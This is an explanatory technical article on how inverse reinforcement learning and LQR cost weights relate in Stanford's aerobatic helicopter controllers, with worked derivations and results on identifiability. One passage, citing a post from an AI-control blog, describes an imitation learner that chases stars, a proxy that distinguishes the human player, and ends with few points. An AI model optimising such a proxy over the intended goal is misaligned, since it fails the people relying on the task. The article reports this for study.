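# Inverse reinforcement learning and the cost weights of the Stanford aerobatic helicopter controllers

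## What do the cost weights in a helicopter controller decide?

Between 2006 and 2010, a group at Stanford University got model helicopters to fly aerobatics without a pilot. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reported the first four manoeuvres: a forward flip, a sideways roll, and two "funnels", in which the helicopter flies sideways around a circle with its body pitched steeply and its tail or nose pointing at the centre. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) added loops, stall-turns, landings with the engine off and entire airshows. The first aircraft was a competition-class hobby helicopter that was four and a half feet long and weighed 13 pounds. A computer chose the stick commands by minimising a cost, which is a sum of squared errors and squared control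 inputs, each multiplied by a cost weight that sets how much it counts.

The helicopters are also a well-known example of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a 2009 commentary on the project in Communications of the ACM, presents the helicopter's reward function as something the system learned from its human pilot. The association has lasted into 2026, when *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* listed the 2010 helicopter article in its references directly after three founding papers on inverse reinforcement learning.

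The 2009 commentary counts both the desirable trajectories and the penalties for straying from them as the reward, then describes how the group learned the trajectories from its pilot. The 2010 article by Abbeel and colleagues instead separates trajectories from rewards, describing inverse reinforcement learning as related work that extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory". In an introductory lecture for *CS 287*, his robotics course at Berkeley, Abbeel (2009) listed trajectory learning among the helicopter's techniques and put inverse reinforcement learning under a four-legged robot. One lecture slide is weak evidence, but it suggests that "reward" refers to more than one thing here. To distinguish them, we need to look at how the controller works.

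### The aircraft and its basic trade-off

Twelve numbers describe the helicopter's motion, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Engineers call this a rigid-body state. It leaves out the flexing of the blades and the effect on the flight of air the rotor has already stirred up, both of which are hard to measure or model.

The pilot or the computer has four inputs. Two "cyclic" controls tip the helicopter forwards, backwards or to either side. The tail rotor control turns it about its vertical axis. The "collective" changes the thrust by changing the pitch of all the main blades together. At negative collective, the rotor blows air upwards relative to the body, which lets the helicopter fly upside down.

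A helicopter's four inputs cannot independently control its six kinds of motion (three of travel, three of rotation). Abbeel's course uses the helicopter as an example of an *underactuated* system, one that cannot always accelerate in a chosen direction. The main rotor pushes along a single axis of the body, so the helicopter must lean left before it can move left. Once the body has pitched to vertical during a flip, no input can stop the helicopter from falling, so the controller has to continue the rotation until the helicopter is inverted and then use negative collective to regain height.

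The same limit applies when a helicopter tries to hover level over one point in a wind. The wind carries it away unless it leans into the wind, so the cost weights have to set how much tilt is acceptable to reduce a given position error. A controller that puts too much weight on staying level gets pushed off course, while one that puts too much on position may tip the aircraft to an unsafe angle when correcting a large drift.

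As an invented example, a cost function might put a weight of 1 on squared position error in metres and 100 on squared tilt in radians. One metre of drift then adds as much to the cost as a tenth of a radian of tilt, about 6 degrees, and ten metres adds as much as a whole radian, about 57 degrees. How far the controller leans also depends on the dynamics, but this cost function sets no limit that would rule out 57 degrees. The weight of 100 means little by itself because the weights depend on the units. If position were measured in centimetres, the same preference would need a position weight of 0.0001, with the tilt weight still at 100.

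### From a cost to a controller

In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* gives a score to every state and action, and the best controller has the highest expected total score over the flight. Control engineers usually write a *cost function* and minimise it. For the helicopter, the cost function is the reward function with its sign reversed.

Computing the controller also requires a *dynamics model*, a set of equations that predict how the aircraft responds to its inputs. The 2006 model predicts accelerations from the current velocities, rotation rates and inputs, and a simulator adds up the accelerations over time to get position and orientation. The group chose the form of the equations and fitted the coefficients to recorded flights by linear regression. Finally, the computation requires a *target trajectory*, the sequence of states the helicopter should pass through, one for each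 time step.

If the dynamics were linear, the rest would be textbook work. The *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR, deals with a system of the form

s(t+1) = A(t)s(t) + B(t)u(t) + w(t)

where s is the state, u the inputs, w random noise, and A and B matrices that describe the dynamics. To follow a trajectory, the designer replaces the state with the error e(t), the difference between the actual state and the target state at that moment, and charges at each step

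e'Qe + u'Ru

The prime turns a column of numbers into a row. If the matrices Q and R have entries only on their diagonals, this is an ordinary weighted sum: the first weight times the first error squared, plus the second weight times the second error squared, and so on through the inputs. R here is a matrix of weights, but the helicopter papers also use the letter for the reward function. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe the state term as "What state errors do we care about?" and the input term as "How much does the effort hurt?" The two terms usually compete, as Stanford's lecture notes on LQR point out, because a large input can drive the error to zero fast.

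The optimal controller for this problem is remarkably simple:

u(t) = −K(t)e(t)

The *feedback gain* K sets how much of each input to apply per unit of each error. With twelve errors and four inputs, K holds 48 numbers, and it can differ at every time step. The 2006 tail-in funnel lasted 80 seconds at ten commands a second, so it needed more than 38,000 gains, too many to set by hand. Dynamic programming computes them, working backwards from the final step. The designer influences them only through Q and R, which held a couple of dozen weights in the 2006 work.

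A helicopter's dynamics are far from linear, and the group dealt with this by a method that the 2006 paper calls *differential dynamic programming*, or DDP. It repeats two steps:

1. Simulate the current controller, and approximate the dynamics by a linear system around each point of the resulting trajectory.
2. Solve the LQR problem for those linear systems, and make the solution the new current controller.

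The first round has no controller to simulate, so it linearises around the target trajectory. This failed for the flips and rolls because the hand-made target was too far from anything the helicopter could fly. The group instead started with a fake model in which the helicopter follows the target almost automatically, then gradually shifted to the real one. In 2010 Abbeel and colleagues noted that DDP proper has a higher-order term that their version omits, and called their version Gauss–Newton LQR. By then they were also re-solving the problem in flight, 20 times a second, over the next two seconds of the trajectory. With suitable step sizes the procedure converges to a local optimum, though they knew of no guarantee about how good that optimum is.

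The cost is quadratic from the start, so DDP approximates only the dynamics. It finds a good controller for a given Q and R, but it does not change those weights or assess whether they are good. This separation explains why two different fields can use the helicopter as a showpiece. The University of Washington's course presents it under the title "LQR in Action", which is accurate regardless of who or what chose the weights.

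### An example with one variable

A single error and a single input are enough to see what a weight does. Let x be the distance from the target and u a correction, with

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + noise

and a cost of qx² + ru² at each step. Here q is the weight on error and r the weight on effort.

Suppose the task goes on indefinitely. Apart from a term for the noise, which no choice of input can change, the lowest total cost from position x has the form Px² for some number P. The best input now minimises today's cost plus the cost from wherever it leads:

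qx² + ru² + P(x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kx with K = P/(P + r). Putting this back and requiring that the total equal Px² gives P² − qP − qr = 0, so

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

With q = r = 1, P is 1.618 and K is 0.618, so the controller removes about 62% of the error at each step. Raising r to 10 lowers K to 0.270. Three steps after a one-metre disturbance, about 6 centimetres of error remain with r = 1, compared with about 39 with r = 10.

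If q = r = 4, P becomes four times as large, and K is 0.618 again. Multiplying every weight by four multiplies every controller's cost by four, so the same controller still has the lowest cost. The lowest-cost controller therefore depends only on the ratios between the weights.

The table also includes a case with a heavy weight on error. The averages are for long flights with a noise variance of 1.

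| Error weight q | Effort weight r | Gain K | Mean squared error | Mean squared input | Mean squared error with an unmodelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.270 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 2.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.916 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 8.55 |

Going by the fourth and fifth columns, the weights set the trade-off between effort and error. More effort reduces error, but with diminishing returns. The step from r = 1 to q = 10 nearly doubles the squared input and cuts the squared error by only about a seventh. Each controller is optimal for a different preference between the two.

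The last column assumes that the position measurement reaches the controller one step late, and that the model used to compute K left out this delay. The controller with the heaviest weight on error now has by far the largest error. The error follows x(t+1) = x(t) − Kx(t−1), plus noise, and at all three gains a disturbance causes an oscillation whose size is multiplied by √K at each step. At K = 0.270 that factor is 0.52, and the oscillation dies out almost at once. At K = 0.916 it is 0.957, and the oscillation takes about 16 steps to halve, or 1.6 seconds at ten commands a second.

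Delay is a reasonable fault to choose, because Abbeel and colleagues found in 2006 that the lag from a sensor filter, together with noise in the state estimates, hurt performance most in the group's simulator tests. The real helicopter can differ from its model in many other ways. The weight on effort therefore both reflects a preference for gentle control and keeps the controller from making large control inputs based on predictions that are somewhat off. The second function has nothing to do with what the pilot or anyone else values.

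### Features, target trajectory and weights

The cost breaks down into three parts, and whoever builds the controller has to get each of them from somewhere.

The *features* are the squared quantities that appear in the cost. Omitting one is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Position error, orientation error and input size are obvious candidates, and others come from experience with the helicopter. Both the 2006 and the 2010 costs penalise the change in each input from one time step to the next, which discourages jerky control. Both also include running totals of past error, so that the controller counteracts the lasting offset a steady wind would otherwise cause.

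The *target trajectory* defines where the error is zero. It is hard to specify because a trajectory for a flip has to look like a flip and also be one the helicopter can fly. Checking that the helicopter can fly it requires an accurate model of the aircraft in every attitude it passes through. Abbeel (2011) described the target for one of the group's first attempts at flips as "meticulously hand-engineered". For the later airshows, the group instead estimated the target from several of the pilot's demonstrations, assuming that each was imperfect in a different way.

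The *weights* then set how much each feature counts relative to the others. Their choice matters more when the helicopter can't fly the target trajectory exactly. If it can, and the cost counts inputs only as departures from the ones that fly the target, then with a perfect model and still air every error is zero and so is the cost, whatever the weights. The weights matter in that case only when a gust or a modelling error knocks the helicopter off its path, and they determine how it returns. If the target is impossible to fly, some error always remains, and the weights determine throughout the manoeuvre which errors the controller tolerates.

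The target trajectory and the cost weights are easy to confuse because the group used one name, *apprenticeship learning*, for all its uses of an expert's demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, the 2009 article by Coates, Abbeel and Ng, describes using demonstrations to obtain a dynamics model along with "appropriate choices of target trajectories and reward parameters". The claim that the helicopter learned its reward from a pilot could therefore refer to the trajectory, the weights, or both, and the two have quite different histories.

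Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of an expert and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal or close to it. In the usual set-up, described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a person chooses a form for the reward with adjustable parameters, and the algorithm searches for the parameters that best explain what the expert did. For the helicopter, the features and the target trajectory are already fixed, so those parameters are the weights. The textbook adds that the problem is ill-posed, since several reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour. In the one-variable example, a pilot with q = r = 1 would fly identically to one with q = r = 4.

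## How would inverse reinforcement learning find the weights from a pilot's flight?

For the 2006 manoeuvres, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and then used an algorithm that two of them, Abbeel and Ng, had published in 2004 in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example was driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else. Showing someone good driving is much easier than writing down a reward function for it. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could specify such a function for "driving well". In their experience, engineers usually adjust the reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right.

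Copying the driver's path would be simpler still. In 1997 Atkeson and Schaal made a robot arm follow a demonstrated trajectory by penalising the squared deviation from it. Abbeel and Ng objected that this fails on a highway because the traffic is different every time. The helicopter is a slightly odd use of their method, because its controller already has a target trajectory and squared penalties and lacks only the weights.

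### Reducing a flight to a few numbers

The algorithm assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding up the results. The features may also depend on the inputs, as some of the helicopter's do. Sensible reward weights for the helicopter's squared errors and inputs are negative.

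The expected total reward of a controller π then depends on the flight only through the total of each feature. These totals are the *feature expectations*:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count a little less. The controller's expected total reward is w·μ(π). With the 24 features of the 2006 helicopter, a reward of this form depends on the pilot's flying only through 24 numbers, which the group could estimate by averaging over recorded flights.

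Suppose now that a controller's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any weights whose length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The controller and the expert therefore earn nearly the same reward under every such set of weights, including the expert's own, so nobody needs to know which set is the expert's. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents this as a change of goal, from recovering the true weights to finding a controller that matches the expert's feature expectations.

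### How the search proceeds

Abbeel and Ng gave two versions. The *max-margin* version runs as follows:

1. Pick any controller and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest possible lead over the best of the controllers found so far. Call this lead the margin, t.
3. If t is no larger than the chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best controller for these weights by ordinary reinforcement learning.
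5. Compute the new controller's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning. Step 4 is the ordinary problem of finding a controller for a given reward, which DDP handles on the helicopter. Abbeel and Ng assumed for simplicity that step 4 returns the best controller, but DDP guarantees only a local optimum. This gap is manageable in principle, because *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) keeps the same loop and requires only a near-optimal controller at this step.

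Step 2 uses the same calculation as a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points. One class is a single point, the expert's feature expectations, and the other is the feature expectations of the controllers found so far. The weights are the direction in which the gap between the two classes is widest.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, calls the weights a classifier, a rule for telling the human from the imitations. In its example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learning program cannot do. Collecting a star then becomes a good sign that the player is human. A program trained on that rule may spend the game chasing stars and finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. The weights at each step reflect whatever most distinguishes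 the expert from the controllers tried so far, which can be something the expert hardly cares about.

The second version, the *projection* method, replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a little arithmetic. It keeps one running point μ̄, which starts at the first controller's feature expectations. Whenever step 5 produces a new point μ_new, the method draws a line from μ̄ through μ_new and moves μ̄ to the place on that line nearest the expert:

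μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ_new − μ̄), where α = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖²

The next weights are the remaining difference, w = μ_E − μ̄, and t is its length. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) showed that this procedure is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, a general optimisation method from 1956. They then used a refinement of that method that removes bad early controllers. With the refinement, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas in the original analysis it grows slightly faster than 1/ε².

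### What the guarantee covers

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop. With k features, the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k / ((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1−γ)ε))

They also bounded the number of demonstrations. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

These are worst-case figures. For 24 features, a tolerance of ε(1−γ) = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the second formula gives about 33,000 demonstrations. The driving tests below used one demonstration per driving style.

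When the algorithm stops, it returns every controller it has found. Whatever the expert's true weights are, at least one of these controllers does as well as the expert to within ε, but which one depends on those unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng gave two ways to handle this. The designer can look through the controllers and pick an acceptable one, which requires examining at most k + 1 of them, or compute the mixture whose feature expectations come closest to the expert's. To use the mixture, the designer draws one controller at random at the start of each run and keeps it to the end. The mixture matches the expert only on average over many runs, which is a greater concern for a helicopter than for a simulated car, since a single bad draw could wreck the aircraft.

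The guarantee does not cover the weights. Abbeel and Ng wrote in their abstract that "we may never recover the expert's reward function". The guarantee also sets no minimum standard for the intermediate controllers, so a controller from the third round can be terrible without contradicting either theorem.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that an apprentice that matches the expert will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". Their alternative can beat the expert because it uses prior knowledge of whether each feature is good or bad. For k features, it needs on the order of log k rounds, while the projection method's bound is on the order of k log k. A helicopter designer has this prior knowledge, because a larger position error is never desirable in itself.

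Two of the assumptions matter for aircraft. The first is that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If this is only approximately true, the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest discrepancy. The second is that every feature lies between 0 and 1, which the proof uses to limit how far apart any two controllers can be. A squared position error has no upper limit, so a helicopter flying out of the field can keep adding to its feature totals, whereas a car in a simulated lane can change its totals by only a limited amount in one step.

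### The gridworld and the simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid in which an agent tries to move one cell at a time and goes in a random direction 30% of the time. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. The 64 features recorded which region the agent was in. The expert followed the best possible policy, and the algorithm was given the expert's movements but not the rewards.

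The two versions converged at similar rates over 30 rounds, with the projection method slightly ahead. The learner came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's move in every cell where one had been demonstrated, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. Two other methods imitated how often the expert moved in each direction within a region, and they never reached the expert's level however many demonstrations they had. The algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations when it was given the regions that had rewards, but not the size of those rewards.

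This is good evidence that the method can learn from little data when its assumptions hold. The test was designed to meet them, with an optimal expert, a true reward that was an exact weighted sum of the features, and a step 4 that the algorithm could solve exactly.

The driving test was closer to the helicopter problem because a person provided the demonstrations. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than everything else on the road, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant driving off the road. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them very bad. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and a person then inspected the resulting policies and chose one.

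| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned driver | Reward weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.00% | 0.01% | −0.0767 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.67% | 13.32% | +0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | +0.1079 |
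| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | +0.0094 |

The learned drivers reproduced every style recognisably, though not always closely. The demonstrator who was trying to hit cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, and the learned driver spent 32%.

Abbeel and Ng thought the weights generally made intuitive sense, but repeated that their theory does not guarantee anything about them. The collision weights have the right sign for the first four styles. In the fifth, the demonstrator ignored the other cars, so the natural collision weight is zero, but the algorithm gave collisions a small reward. In the first style, the demonstrator preferred the middle lane to the left lane, yet their weights were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. These mismatches don't harm the imitation, but they would mislead anyone who read the weights as the driver's preferences.

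A person also had to choose among the policies, and in a simulator the bad ones did no harm. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives an example in which the learned policy was unsafe. Zhou and Li ran the algorithm on an 8 by 8 grid with a few unsafe cells. The expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering one within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations happened to reach the goal without doing so. The algorithm assigned a high value to the goal but did not distinguish the unsafe cells from the ordinary cells around them. Its policy entered an unsafe cell 82.6% of the time. When Zhou and Li added a program that checked each policy and fed its failures back into the search, the figure fell to 19.0%, within a limit of 20%. The check needed a definition of "unsafe" from outside the demonstrations.

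### A run on the one-variable controller

The one-variable example from the previous section, with its correction u = −Kx and a noise variance of 1, is small enough to follow the algorithm round by round. The features are x² and u². It is convenient to use their averages per step over a long flight in place of discounted totals, and Zahavy and colleagues note that their analysis of the algorithm carries over to averages. For a gain K between 0 and 2 the averages are

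mean x² = 1 / (K(2−K)), mean u² = K / (2−K)

Suppose the pilot flies with a gain of K = 0.5, which gives a mean x² of 1.3333 and a mean u² of 0.3333. From the formulas in the previous section, K = P/(P + r), so K = 0.5 requires P = r. Substituting this into P² − qP − qr = 0 gives r = 2q. The pilot flies as if squared effort mattered twice as much as squared error.

The algorithm uses only the two averages. Suppose it starts with equal weights, q = r. The resulting controller has K = 0.618, with a mean x² of 1.1708 and a mean u² of 0.4472. On average, it uses larger control inputs than the pilot and stays closer to the target.

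Both versions of the algorithm now look at the pilot's averages minus the controller's:

(1.3333 − 1.1708, 0.3333 − 0.4472) = (+0.1625, −0.1139)

The projection method uses this vector directly as the next reward weights, and the max-margin method uses the same vector scaled to length 1. The second number is reasonable because it penalises effort, but the first rewards position error. The pilot had more position error than the controller, so both methods treat it as characteristic of the pilot's flying.

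No controller is best for this reward. Starting at the target, a push of size u lowers the reward by 0.1139u² now and raises it by 0.1625u² at the next step because of the error it has created, so a bigger push always gives a higher total reward. On a real aircraft, where the inputs are limited, the controller would push the stick as far as it goes, away from the target.

A designer would spot this and insist that the weights may only penalise. The max-margin step then has to choose cost weights q and r, neither of them negative and with a combined length of at most 1, that make the controller look as bad as possible next to the pilot. The margin is

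t = −0.1625q + 0.1139r

Any weight on error reduces it, so the answer is q = 0 and r = 1, which puts all the weight on the control input. When only input is penalized, the optimal controller does nothing (K = 0), so nothing corrects the errors caused by noise. After ten seconds at ten commands a second, the expected squared error is 100, which is 75 times the pilot's average, and it continues to grow.

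The algorithm went from a slightly overactive controller to one that would lose the aircraft, even though its first guess was quite good. Under the pilot's own weights, q = 1 and r = 2, the pilot's flying has a cost of 2.000 per step and the first controller's has a cost of 2.065, only 3.3% more.

A first guess that makes the controller too gentle leads to the opposite fault. With r = 10q, the gain is 0.270, and the controller has more error and less effort than the pilot. The penalty-only step then puts all the weight on error and none on effort, so the best controller has K = 1 and corrects for the whole error at every step. This works in the model, but with the late measurement from the earlier delay example, √K is 1, so the oscillation never dies out and noise keeps adding to it.

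In *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019), Cai, Hong and colleagues study the same kind of problem, with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Their algorithm is different and adjusts the weights and the controller in alternating small steps. They say badly behaved intermediate rewards are one reason inverse reinforcement learning is often unstable in practice. They require every weight to stay between two positive limits, and prove that with small enough steps each controller along the way keeps the modelled system stable. In the one-variable case, stability means that 1 − K lies strictly between −1 and 1. The do-nothing controller has K = 0, so it just fails because 1 − K is exactly 1.

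A lower limit on the weights is enough to make the example work. The table shows the max-margin run when it starts from equal weights, keeps both weights at or above 0.1, and stops at a margin of 0.01. The last column gives each controller's extra cost compared with the pilot, calculated with the pilot's weights.

| Round | Error weight q | Effort weight r | Margin | Gain K of new controller | Extra cost |
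|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | equal | equal | – | 0.618 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.995 | 0.097 | 0.271 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.958 | 0.062 | 0.418 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.473 | 0.881 | 0.023 | 0.512 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0.372 | 0.928 | 0.002 | stop | – |

The algorithm's controllers still get worse before they get better, but the last one is almost indistinguishable from the pilot. Its weights have a ratio r/q of 1.86, and the weights when the algorithm stops have a ratio of 2.50. The pilot's ratio is 2, so both estimates are slightly wrong even though the imitation is excellent. The designer also chose the floor of 0.1, which nothing in the pilot's flight implies.

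This example is an illustration, not a reconstruction of what went wrong at Stanford. Abbeel and colleagues reported that the weights from the algorithm's iterations were often unsafe to fly, so they chose weights by hand, but they did not explain the cause. It may have been extreme intermediate weights or errors in the dynamics model, and the two could easily combine, as they do with K = 1 and a late measurement. The algorithm doesn't require anyone to fly the intermediate controllers, since a simulator can supply their feature expectations. But in a simulator that omits the delay, the controller with K = 1 would hold its position better than the pilot.

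## Can a pilot's flight determine the weights?

The 2004 algorithm ended its one-variable run with an almost perfect copy of the pilot and a slightly wrong ratio of weights. The pilot's flying did contain the right ratio. In that example K = P/(P + r) and P² = q(P + r), and eliminating P gives

r/q = (1 − K)/K²

An observer who measures the pilot's gain as 0.5 can calculate a weight ratio of 2 without a search. The formula is rather sensitive, since a measured gain of 0.45 gives 2.7 and one of 0.55 gives 1.5. The formula also fails for some controllers that work. A controller with K = 1.2 overcorrects each error by a fifth and still settles on the target, but the formula gives a negative ratio because no pair of positive weights makes that behaviour optimal.

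### Kalman's question

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the general problem in his 1964 paper *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* He started with a controller and asked whether there is a quadratic cost for which it is optimal, instead of choosing a cost and computing the controller from it.

His answer covers systems with one input, constant weights and no end time. Suppose an engineer cuts the control loop where the command enters the aircraft and feeds in a steady oscillation of frequency ω. The oscillation passes through the aircraft and the controller and comes back altered. The *return difference* is the signal that went in minus the signal that came back. For dynamics dx/dt = Ax + Bu and a controller u = −Kx, it equals

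1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B

where I is the identity matrix and i the square root of −1. A stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when the size of this number is at least 1 at every frequency. In physical terms, the feedback must never amplify a disturbance that enters at the input.

For a helicopter that moves along one line, let x be the position error, v the velocity and u the input, which sets the acceleration. If the pilot applies u = −k₁x − k₂v, Kalman's condition reduces to k₂² ≥ 2k₁. With the input weight set to 1, the weights that make this control law optimal are k₁² on squared position error and k₂² − 2k₁ on squared velocity.

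A pilot with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2 therefore flies as if the weights were 1 and 2. A pilot with k₁ = k₂ = 1 also reaches the target, but if he starts at rest one metre away, he overshoots by 16 centimetres. The formula gives his velocity weight as −1, which rewards speed. His flying is safe, but no quadratic cost of the usual kind accounts for it, because such a cost can explain an overshoot of at most about 4 centimetres here.

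The real helicopter has four inputs. In *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, Zhang and Ringh (2023) credit later researchers with conditions for systems with several inputs. These conditions are linear matrix inequalities, which standard software can check for a given gain matrix.

### Costs that share a controller

Once some cost explains the pilot, others do too. Rescaled weights always share a controller, so at best the pilot's flight determines ratios.

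Full matrices allow a less obvious kind of ambiguity. An off-diagonal entry c in Q adds a term 2cxv to the cost of the one-line helicopter. Since v is the rate of change of x, this term is the rate of change of cx², and over a whole flight it adds up to

c(x_end² − x_start²)

The term adds the same amount, −c·x_start², for every controller that brings the error to zero, so it can't affect which of them is best. The controller u = −x − 2v is optimal for weights of 1 and 2 combined with any c between −√2 and √2. These cost functions produce identical flights even though they represent different preferences. A positive c penalizes moving away from the target and rewards moving towards it.

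Zhang and Ringh proved that this is normal for long flights. If a system has fewer inputs than states and Q penalizes every possible error, there is always another Q that produces the same gain, even when the observer knows R. If the system has as many inputs as states and the observer knows R, Q is unique.

With a fixed end time, x_end is no longer zero, so the extra term can affect the controller. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that Q is unique if the observer knows how the controlled system behaves at each step and the flight covers at least n + 2 time points, where n is the number of states (14 points for a helicopter). *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for unique recovery when R is also unknown.

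These results need a known end time, and they also depend on the cost of the final state. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026) showed in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* that an unknown weight on the final state brings the ambiguity back, since it can cancel the c·x_end² term. They recovered uniqueness by assuming that the final weight is a known multiple of Q and that the data meet a certain condition. Both the end time and the final weight seem hard to establish for a human pilot, who doesn't plan a flip by minimising a cost up to a set moment.

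### Counting the unknowns

With 12 states and 4 inputs, the gain matrix K has 48 entries. A full symmetric Q has 78 independent entries and a full symmetric R has 10. Removing the overall scale leaves 87 unknowns. If both matrices are diagonal, only 12 + 4 − 1 = 15 unknowns remain.

Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) proved a theorem based on this comparison in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*. They studied a controller that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, applies the first input and then plans again, much as the later Stanford controllers did. For a purely quadratic cost, an observer can identify the unknowns only if there are no more of them than entries in the gain matrix. The full Q and R matrices have 39 more unknowns than the gain matrix has entries, so they can't be identified however long the pilot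 flies. Even if R were known, Zhang and Ringh's equations would leave 36 numbers in Q undetermined.

The diagonal cost passes this test easily. The weights can therefore be identified in large part because the engineers chose, before looking at any flight, to penalize only separate squared terms. If a pilot's real preferences include a cross term such as 2cxv, fitting a diagonal cost to the one-line helicopter will still return weights of 1 and 2, with no sign that a term is missing.

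The weights may not be identifiable even when the gain matrix has more entries than there are weight ratios. Suppose a helicopter's height and heading each behave like the one-variable example, with separate inputs and no effect on each other. There are four weights, so three ratios, and the gain matrix has four entries. But changing both heading weights from 1 to 4, while both height weights stay at 1, leaves the controller exactly the same. The flight shows how the pilot trades height error against thrust and heading error against tail rotor input, but not how much a metre of height matters compared with a degree of heading, because he never has to give up one for the other.

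A real helicopter's controls interact, which helps determine the ratios between the weights. Where the interaction is weak, the corresponding ratio will be hard to estimate even if it is unique in theory.

### Why a flawless flight is uninformative

An undisturbed flight along an achievable target can have zero cost whatever the weights. Such a flight is optimal for all weights, so it isn't evidence for any particular choice of them. Only deviations from the target, and how the pilot recovers from them, carry information about the weights.

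Jin and colleagues proved a more general version for exact observations. With a purely quadratic cost, a new observation adds nothing if its state is a weighted sum of states already observed. An observation of zero error therefore never adds anything, and neither does a second drift to the left along the same line as the first, even if it is twice as large. To learn a complete gain matrix for 12 states, an observer needs 12 errors, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The observer must therefore see the pilot recover from enough different mixtures of errors in tilt, spin, speed and position.

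During a flip, the best gain also changes from moment to moment. Yu and colleagues' method estimates the gain separately at each instant by comparing many flights, so it needs at least 12 flights with independent errors at that instant. An observer who assumes that the same diagonal weights apply throughout the flip can combine data from different moments and may need fewer flights.

Small deviations provide little information and also make the estimated gain more sensitive to measurement noise. In the error bound that Yu and colleagues derived for the gain, halving every deviation while keeping the same noise roughly doubles the possible error. A skilled pilot on a calm day deviates little, so a recording of his flight is a poor source of weights, though it is an excellent source for a target trajectory.

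The helicopter will deviate from a target it cannot fly, even in still air, but these deviations are evidence about the pilot's preferences only if he was trying to fly that target.

### Errors in the model, the pilot and the target

The formula r/q = (1 − K)/K² shows how far wrong an observer can be. In the table below, the pilot gives equal weight to error and effort, and the noise has variance 1. The observer fits a single gain to the recorded positions and inputs, assuming that the pilot sees the current position and aims for zero.

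| What the observer has wrong | Gain measured | Inferred r/q (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 1.0 |
| The model overstates the effect of the input by 20% | 0.618 | 0.68 |
| The pilot sees the position one step late | 0.278 | 9.3 |
| The pilot aims one metre to the side of the assumed target | 0.333 | 6.0 |

In the second row, the observer measures the pilot correctly but uses a dynamics model that overstates the input's effect. An input with more effect calls for a smaller gain, so the observer concludes that the pilot cares less about effort than he does. The wrong weights still give the right controller in the faulty model, where a ratio of 0.68 produces a gain of 0.618, the same as the pilot's. But if the engineers later correct the model and keep the weights, the gain rises to 0.684, because the weights were compensating for the model's error.

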